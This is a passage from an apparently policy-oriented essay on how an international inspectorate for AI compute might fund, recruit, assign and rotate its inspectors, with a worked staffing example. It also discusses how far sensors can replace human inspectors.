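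The inspectorate could charge a fee for each declared chip, which would be simple to collect but would give owners another reason to hide chips. Contributions based on national income would avoid this. The states with the most AI compute would probably still pay the largest shares, so they could threaten to withhold money after an unwelcome report. A budget fixed for several years would weaken the threat. It would also prevent interruptions like those at BIS, whose visiting teams, GAO found, generally travel only after Congress has approved that year's money.

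**Recruitment.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. No international organisation is likely to match that. But counting chips, checking seals and reading power meters is work for electricians, data centre technicians and hardware engineers, who are more numerous and cost less to hire. The inspectorate would need a smaller group of AI specialists to judge whether a declared training run is genuine.

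Many of the inspectorate's specialists would come from the companies they would inspect. Excluding them all would leave the inspectorate short of expertise, so a better rule would bar each one from inspecting a recent employer's sites for a few years. Secondment would bring in specialists more quickly, but UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests that the inspectorate should employ and pay them itself. Mixed-nationality teams would also make it harder for one government to use an inspection for its own purposes.

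**Cooling-off.** A ban on joining inspected companies could cover most of the best-paid jobs in the field, because a few companies dominate it. Paying inspectors during the ban would make it fairer. If 17 inspectors left each year and each received a final year's salary of $130,000, the cost would be about $2.2 million a year. A specialist who could earn $500,000 at an AI company would still give up $370,000 by waiting, so some would refuse to become inspectors. The inspectorate could limit the ban to companies whose sites the person had inspected in the previous two years. Rotating an inspector to another company's site would then widen the ban, a drawback that would matter much less in fields with more employers.

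**Assignment and refusal.** Drawing teams by lot makes it harder to benefit from a corrupt inspector. If a company had won over one of 12 qualified inspectors, a randomly drawn team of three would include that person a quarter of the time, and always with two colleagues. But a state could accept many electricians and refuse nearly every expert in chip tampering, leaving almost nobody in that speciality to draw from. An agreement could therefore require each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors in every speciality.

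An AI inspectorate would also have to decide when to tell the state its inspectors' names. Under the START I procedure, the inspecting side named its team before it named the site. The inspectorate could do the same, so that a company would not know in advance which inspectors to prepare for.

A back-check, in which a second team repeats an inspector's count, is more powerful inside a data centre than across a treaty's whole territory. Suppose a building has 1,000 racks, and an inspector falsely records 20 of them as complete. If a second team recounts 100 racks chosen at random, it has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. The recount has to start before anyone can move chips from another building to fill the gaps. The inspectorate would also need a separate check on the analysts who look for hidden sites.

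Inspectors who count chips do not need to see a company's models or code. Baker and colleagues propose devices, examined by both sides, that could intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work without revealing the contents. Such devices would protect companies' secrets and leave fewer inspectors with anything valuable to sell. They would also make unexpected results harder for inspectors to explain. If a device reports a mismatch, somebody has to find out whether the cause is a violation or a software fault, and that may require the information the device is meant to conceal.

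### A staffing example

The burden of rotation depends heavily on whether inspectors leave the inspectorate or only the site. The following figures are invented, except the six months of initial training, which matches the IAEA's course. In this example, the inspectorate has 120 inspectors and hires at an even rate, and everyone stays until the limit.

| Rule | Hires a year | Share of staff time in training | Inspectors with at least two years' service |
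|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year tenure limit | About 17 | 7% | About 86 |
| Three-year tenure limit | 40 | 17% | 40 |
| Move to a new site every two years | No extra hires | 4% | No change |

Under the seven-year limit, an inspectorate of 120 would hire about 17 people a year. Each spends half a year in training, so training would use about 8.6 of the 120 inspector-years available annually. Under a three-year limit, the inspectorate would hire 40 people a year, and training would use 20 inspector-years.

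Site rotation takes less staff time because an experienced inspector needs to learn only the new building. If everyone moves every two years, 60 people move each year. Giving each of them a month of site training takes five inspector-years, or about 4% of total staff time. Combining site rotation with the seven-year limit would take about 11%, still less than the three-year limit alone.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of moving, such as family disruption. It also assumes that inspectors can learn a data centre in one month. If it took six months, rotating every two years would use 25% of staff time and cost more than the three-year limit. Nobody has measured how long it takes, and no study supports a two-year interval for data centres in particular.

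Inspectors may also leave before they reach any limit. If they left for better-paid industry jobs after an average of four years, the inspectorate would need 30 hires a year, and training would take 12.5% of staff time. A seven-year limit would then affect few people, and raising pay might preserve more experience than changing the limit.

Replacing inspectors one at a time keeps some knowledge at every site. Suppose four inspectors cover a data centre and each stays for two years. If all four leave together, the new team starts with no experience of the site. If one leaves every six months, the newcomer joins colleagues who have been there for six, 12 and 18 months. The team's experience averages 12 months over two years under either schedule, but staggering avoids periods when every inspector is new to the site.

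Staggered rotation can also pass on bad habits. A newcomer who learns the job from three colleagues may learn which alarms to ignore, as recruits at the New York Fed seem to have learned deference. Occasional visits by inspectors from another site would help, as would back-checks by people who had never worked with the team. Moving inspectors between companies as well as buildings would also help, since a company with many data centres may use the same managers to deal with inspectors at all of them.

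Written records matter as much as the rotation schedule. In 2020 the US State Department told BIS that it did not want to review certain types of firearms export to 47 countries. None of the officials GAO later interviewed in the bureaus that review such exports knew about these instructions. They had not been in those jobs in 2020, and the department often fills such posts with diplomats who move every few years. A compute inspectorate could lose track of decisions in the same way, for example if a former team had agreed to leave one room out of its routine inspections. An expiry date on every such exemption would force each new team to review it.

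### Whether sensors make rotation unnecessary

How long inspectors stay at a site may matter less if machines do most of the monitoring, because friendship with a site manager or the prospect of a job can't influence a power meter's readings. Continuous monitoring also leaves a record that people elsewhere can review, so an inspector at the site is less able to hide a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors, and their proposed AI organisation would use on-site inspection mainly as a backstop.

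Verification cannot yet rely mainly on technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the verification equipment in and near chips until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that suppliers may be untrustworthy. In the meantime, verification would depend more on people, and more of its weaknesses would come from them.

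Even good equipment needs people to design, install, repair and update it. UNSCOM's cameras worked in Iraq, but, by Gellman's account, the American technicians who maintained the system used it to spy. A technician in a data centre could instead leave a sensor slightly out of adjustment, so that it missed extra chips. This would be harder to spot than a false report, because every later inspector would rely on the sensor's faulty readings in good faith.

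Automation can also concentrate the risk. In the staffing example, a corrupt inspector can affect one of the 30 sites. If ten technicians maintained the sensors, each would be responsible for three sites, and a programmer who could alter the sensors' shared software might affect all 30 at once. The inspectorate would have fewer people to protect from capture, but each would be a more valuable target.

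Automated monitoring therefore changes who needs to rotate. Staff who only read a meter and send the result to headquarters could stay at a site for a long time at little risk. Technicians need stricter rules, such as working in pairs drawn by lot and never servicing the same equipment twice in a row. A different team could test the sensors, for instance by switching on a known number of chips and checking that the power reading rose by the right amount. It may be impossible to rotate the few people who understand the software, so several member states could inspect and approve each update before it reached any site.

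The inspectorate would also need rules for the people who interpret alarms. If a sensor produces 40 false alarms a month, someone will raise its threshold or start to dismiss its warnings. That decision might be sensible, or it might reflect the same loss of attention that affects an inspector on a familiar route. A second analyst who did not know which site the data came from could review a random sample of dismissed alarms. This would test the first analyst's judgement without moving them from a site they know.
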